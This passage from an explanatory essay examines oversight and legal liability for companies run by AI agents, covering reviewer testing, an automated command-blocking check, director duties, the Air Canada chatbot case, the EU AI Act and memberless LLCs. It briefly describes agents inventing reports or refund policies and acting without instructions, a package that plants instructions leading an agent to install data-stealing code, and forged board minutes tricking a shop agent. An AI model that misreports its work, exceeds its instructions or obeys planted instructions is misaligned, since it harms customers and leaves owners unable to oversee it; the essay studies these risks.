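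Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing the reviewer. A company can plant known errors in the agents' work to see whether the person catches them, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images. A board that approves three out of four planted errors has good reason to take a break. Someone must make sure that planted errors never reach a customer, and a one-person board would need a program to plant them at unpredictable times. Some of their other suggestions need more than one person, such as dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts among several reviewers.

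### A second agent as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well early and late in a session. The human testers caught six of the 116 commands that it missed. Having a person click through prompts after the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught only to 89.6 per cent.

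Results from real sessions also favour auto mode, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also doesn't report the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't settle how much useful work the check obstructs.

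Willison (2026), the programmer who quoted part of Claudius's instructions, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous actions. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. In one such attack, an ordinary-looking software package could contain instructions for an agent to download a second package that steals its data, and he isn't sure how any automated check would prevent that. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

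In these tests, the agent and its reviewer came from the same provider. A reviewer from another provider might catch mistakes that one company's models share, so it is sensible to try one, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. The owner would also have to pay for a second model and deal with its false alarms. A command that deletes a database is easier to recognise as dangerous than an advertisement that exaggerates what a product can do, so an automated reviewer is a good first filter for technical actions but less suited to judging whether the company is treating its customers honestly.

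### The comparison with corporate boards

Defenders of zero-human companies can reply that no corporate board checks 150 tasks a day. The directors of a large company typically meet several times a year, read papers that managers have prepared, approve the budget and the biggest deals, and step in when something goes wrong. Their company may complete thousands of tasks in an hour. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight of agents means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

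This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the board should read everything, but directors can leave the details alone because other people are responsible for them. Directors have legal duties of their own, but a finance chief who falsifies the accounts may also lose a career or go to prison. Employees further down can refuse to take part or warn the board. Outside auditors compare the accounts with evidence from banks and customers. Auditors and officers do fail, sometimes badly, but a fraud usually has to get past several people who have something to lose.

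Agents with the same titles don't provide this protection. A CFO agent has no career or savings at risk, and terminating it is not a comparable punishment. If it runs on the same model as the CEO and the bookkeeper, their three approvals may not be independent. Oversight by exception also requires someone to recognise and report exceptions. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the agents' warnings tended to get lost.

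ClickUp's agent org chart names a human owner for each agent, who is responsible for making sure it works as intended and for answering its questions. The company has 1,300 employees and 3,000 agents, or a little over two agents per person, compared with eleven for the single board member of Zero Human Corp. Lazzaro doesn't report how many mistakes the owners catch, and ClickUp sells the same technology to customers, so its example shows what the arrangement looks like but not how well it works.

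Naming an owner isn't enough if that person can't do the job. Passi and Singh warn of "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They want organisations to give overseers time, training and authority, and to arrange access to records and independent review before anything goes wrong. Unlike an employee who has to watch over somebody else's system, the owner of a zero-human company chose the arrangement and keeps the profits, but may be just as unable to see a failure coming.

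Many small companies have one director and no outside auditor, but that director usually does much of the work, or sits near the people who do, and would notice if reported sales doubled while the phone stayed silent. A zero-human company also has no outside auditor, and its board is as far from the work as a large corporation's. The owner could hire an accountant to compare the agents' reports with the bank's records. At $100 an hour, four hours a month would cost $400, almost twice what Zero Human Corp earned in its first 30 days.

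## Who is the company in law, and who answers for what its agents do?

In Paperclip, a company is a record in a database and its board is a user account. Creating the record has no legal effect, so no corporation would exist even if a user named it "Acme Notes, Inc.", gave it a CEO and a CTO, and approved a strategy. If one of its agents promised a customer a refund that never came, the customer would have to sue a person or a registered body, because a database record can't be sued.

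### The operator, with and without a registration

If one person runs agents for profit without registering a company, that person is legally the business. The operator is called a sole proprietor in the US and a sole trader in the UK. The operator makes the contracts, keeps the revenue and owes the debts, and creditors can claim the operator's own savings.

Two operators may have formed a partnership without realising it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites the uniform American rule that two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership. They don't have to sign anything. Two friends who share a Paperclip board and split the profits could each be liable for everything the business owes.

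An American operator who wants protection often registers a limited liability company, or LLC, which can have a single owner, called its member. The LLC makes the contracts and owes the debts. Suppose it has $3,000 in the bank and a customer wins $20,000 for breach of contract. The customer can normally collect only the $3,000, whereas an unregistered operator would owe the full $20,000.

An LLC shields its members from the company's liabilities but not from liability for their own torts, meaning civil wrongs such as negligence, as the law professor Shawn Bayern points out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). This matters more when the staff are software. If a human employee carelessly gives a customer harmful advice, the employee is at fault and the company is liable, but the owner usually isn't. If an agent gives the same advice, there is no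 employee to blame, so the customer's lawyer will ask who chose the model, wrote its instructions and left it unsupervised. In a zero-human company, that is usually the owner. Bayern thinks a designer would probably remain personally liable even if an LLC were created, and suggests that lawmakers could change this to encourage developers to register one.

Courts can also "pierce the veil", or ignore the separation between a company and an owner who has abused it. An owner makes this easier by paying household bills from the same company account that covers token costs.

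A corporation has shareholders who own it, directors who manage it or supervise its management, and officers who run it from day to day. One person can hold all these roles. The person using Paperclip's board account may hold none of them, and could be a contractor who was given the password. A director has legal duties whether or not they have a Paperclip account.

### Directors have to be human

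Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where Section 141(b) of the *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", the legal term for a human being. One person can therefore be the whole board, but an AI agent cannot sit on it. Fagan notes that the same limit applies across the United States. Under a model act on which many states base their laws, shareholders can agree unanimously to do without a board, but they then keep control themselves.

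In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The Act's official notes explain that a company that meets this requirement can also have another company or firm as a director. An AI agent can't be a director because it isn't a legal person. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months. If the company doesn't comply, it and every officer in default commit an offence.

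Parliament has also passed a stricter rule, section 156A, which would require every director to be human, subject to exceptions set by regulation, and would make any other appointment void. In the version of the Act current to August 2026, this section was in force only "for specified purposes".

Some firms have nonetheless announced AI directors and executives. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, an engineering dissertation (Romanova, 2025), lists several. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer. Even Delaware's rule would allow an appointment like Aiden Insight's, because an observer isn't a director.

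Romanova adds that no country had legislation on autonomous AI in corporate governance, and that such systems work practically in a legal vacuum. The lack of AI legislation doesn't establish a legal vacuum, though, because laws that don't mention AI can still apply to it. Delaware's rule, for example, bars AI systems from serving on a board.

Daeenabi, in a student note in the Hastings Law Journal, argues that American corporations should be allowed to appoint AI systems as directors, as well as humans and organisations. Corporate law generally leaves businesses free to arrange their own affairs, and many of the reasons for requiring directors to be human are historical. The proposal would let an AI system vote, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays when its vote breaches a director's duty, since the system has no money of its own.

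### What an agent called CEO can be

Giving an agent the title "CEO" in its settings doesn't make it an officer of a corporation. Under section 142 of the Delaware Code, the bylaws or a board resolution set officers' titles and duties and how the corporation chooses them. The section doesn't explicitly require officers to be natural persons, as section 141(b) does for directors. But it requires a corporation to have officers who can sign its documents, and it provides for their death and resignation. An owner who wants a clear legal position should make a human the chief executive and treat the agent as a tool that person uses.

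In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Bayern quotes a 2006 restatement of American agency law, an influential summary for judges and lawyers: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A faulty program therefore leaves its user in the same legal position as any other faulty equipment would.

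A tool can still commit its user to a contract. If a CEO agent emails a hosting firm to accept an offer at $500 a month, a court would probably treat the email as the company's acceptance, as it would an order from an automatic purchasing system. The agent may have broken an instruction to ask the board before spending $25 or more, but the hosting firm couldn't see that instruction. An employee can often bind a company even when exceeding a spending limit the supplier doesn't know about, and it would be odd if the supplier were worse off because the company had replaced the employee with software.

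Someone who knows about the limit, or who deceives the agent, has a much weaker claim. For example, the Wall Street Journal reporter who used forged board minutes to make a shop's goods free would have had little chance of winning a court claim for more free goods.

Fagan argues that it makes little difference to liability whether the law calls such software a tool or an agent. Owners are responsible for how they use a tool, and most of an agent's acts will fall within the authority its owner gave it. He acknowledges that opinions differ about an AI that clearly ignores explicit instructions, but even then the owner could be liable for careless training or supervision.

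### The chatbot Air Canada tried to disown

A small Canadian case shows how this works for a chatbot's statement. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

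Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

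Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms it didn't produce. A company with a clear, fair term about automated advice might do better. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

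The step is small because the principle is old, so other courts would likely reach similar results. If a zero-human company's support agent invents a refund policy, the company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent acted alone. It can argue that it took reasonable care, for instance by testing the agent on refund questions and correcting errors quickly. An owner who had never read any of the agent's answers would struggle to make that argument.

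### Would approving requests satisfy a director's duties?

Directors also owe duties to the corporation itself, including a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in the Caremark case of 1996. The board must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

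A director would probably not meet this duty just by reviewing and approving agents' requests, because the approval queue leaves out whatever the agents do without asking. If a CMO agent published invented testimonials without asking, a director who had reviewed every request would still have no system for learning about the false advertising.

A more serious effort would start with the laws the company is most likely to break, such as those on advertising, privacy and tax. The director would then arrange regular reports on each, including some not written by the agents, and keep a record of how the company responded to problems. The legal standard is not demanding, because the director only has to make a good-faith effort. A director who did all this but missed a violation would probably not be liable, while one who knew that the agents often invented their reports and never checked any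 would be at much greater risk.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on what others tell them, but the wording does not clearly cover AI agents. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code covers information from officers, employees, board committees, and any other person whom the company has selected with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert. An AI agent is none of these. The section also covers "the records of the corporation", which might include an agent's task log or summary. A human accountant's report is safer to rely on because the section clearly covers it.

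In a company with one owner, the oversight duty may have little practical force. A claim for breach belongs to the corporation, and a sole shareholder who is also the sole director is unlikely to sue. That changes if the company takes on outside investors, or becomes insolvent and a trustee takes over its claims. Until then, customers and regulators are a greater risk to the owner.

### Will directors still need to watch?

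Fagan expects directors to have less need to oversee machines as the machines improve. His example is a company that sells automated tax returns, using software that scans the tax code and updates its own advice. At first, the board may have to decide whether human specialists should check each update. Once the software is better than the specialists, he argues, the directors could fulfil their duty by making sure that it remains better, perhaps just by confirming that someone has installed the latest version.

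Fagan applies the same reasoning to monitoring. If a machine becomes better than people at noticing problems, a board could rely on it as it now relies on honest and competent subordinates, provided the board has good-faith reasons to trust it. Directors would come to resemble trustees, who mainly protect property, and owners could move the parts of a business that run on fixed rules into separate entities. Fagan writes that every corporation today still relies on managers' discretion, because some changes can't be foreseen.

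The argument is persuasive for tasks whose answers someone can check. A tax calculation is right or wrong, so a company can compare the software's error rate with a specialist's. It is harder to measure whether a machine is better at deciding which customers to pursue, or at noticing that an advertisement is technically true but deceptive. The directors would need a way to tell that the machine was still better than people, and that may require human judgement.

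A board also gives courts someone to hold responsible. A court can question a director under oath, order them to pay damages and, in Britain, disqualify them from running companies. A machine couldn't be held responsible in these ways, even if it monitored perfectly. Fagan responds that the owner can be held liable instead. Courts could apply strict liability, which makes an owner pay for harm without proof of carelessness.

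This answer works fairly well for a company with one wealthy owner, but less well for a corporation with thousands of shareholders, who normally risk only the money they invested and may know nothing about its agents. If the corporation runs out of money, an injured customer may get nothing from the shareholders, and no individual will have had a duty to prevent the harm.

The legal scholar Martin Petrin, whom Romanova credits with helping to make the case for AI management, has proposed a more radical change, fused management. One AI system would do the work of both the board and the officers, ending the usual separation between the group that proposes and the group that supervises. Current rules on directors prevent a company from adopting this openly, but a human director who approved whatever the system decided would produce nearly the same result.

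### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight mainly for high-risk uses. The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A human board that approves decisions without reviewing them would probably not meet these requirements.

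Most zero-human companies may never have to meet this requirement, which applies to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for a use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that writes posts for a note-taking app would normally fall outside both categories.

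Employment is also on the list, so an agent that screens human applicants or evaluates human workers could be high-risk, while one that builds an app with other agents may face few duties. If HurumoAI had hired its intern in the EU under these rules, it might have had to appoint a trained person to oversee her AI manager.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU, including those registered in Delaware, if people in the EU use their systems' output.

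Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems meant to work largely without people. They also criticise how it divides duties among the model's maker, the system's maker and the organisation that uses it. A Paperclip company might combine one firm's model with another's orchestration software and the owner's own instructions. If its hiring agent treated applicants unfairly, each party might lack information that another held.

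### A company with nobody in it

All of these rules assume that a person owns or directs the company. In April 2014, a month before Buterin's essay on DAOs, Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company without one. Delaware's rule on directors doesn't stand in the way, because an LLC need not have a board. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), he sets out the method in four steps:

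1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, which requires it to do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC, unlike the software, is a legal person, so it could own property, sign contracts and sue. Its operating agreement would require it to act on the software's decisions.

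The fourth step is the difficult one because the uniform LLC act, which several states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. However, the 90-day rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change. Bayern infers that the founder can write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replies that courts would not allow an LLC without members, even if the statute's wording permits one, because it would defeat the statute's purpose and structure. Bayern answers that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too, but it is now common. He adds that a single willing state would be enough, because other states generally accept the internal rules of a company's home state.

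He also offers ways around the problem. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Each would have a member, but no human would own either. Or human members could stay under an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to overrule the software, for example by requiring more consents than they will ever obtain. These workarounds seem stronger than the original method because a court that insisted an LLC must have a member would find one.

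Another objection is that an agreement to do whatever software decides may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. Fagan considers the LLC the surest route to a company without managers, but thinks existing law probably prohibits such companies.

Customers could sue even a successful memberless LLC, regulators could act against it, and a state could try to dissolve it. If its software couldn't hire a lawyer, the company could lose a lawsuit by failing to respond. The founder could also be liable for negligently deploying a dangerous system.

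An ordinary zero-human company has no reason to try this, because its owner wants the profits and would lose any claim to them by leaving. Someone who wanted to run a service at cost might try it, or a criminal might. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns that companies controlled solely by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime and other antisocial activities, and could move to whichever jurisdiction tolerated them. Bayern quotes LoPucki as saying that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. That prediction depends on far more capable software than the agents that gave away a PlayStation. The more immediate danger is that a person will hide behind a company that appears to have no owner.

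Fagan is concerned with this kind of hiding, especially to avoid tax. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that if an agent sets up a second business without instructions, nobody owns the new agents it creates. Fagan would give them to the original agent's owner, on the same principle that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. If nobody can trace that owner and the software runs on rented servers, he would give it to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for capturing software that wasn't otherwise worth the trouble, and the new owner would have to pay tax on the software's income.
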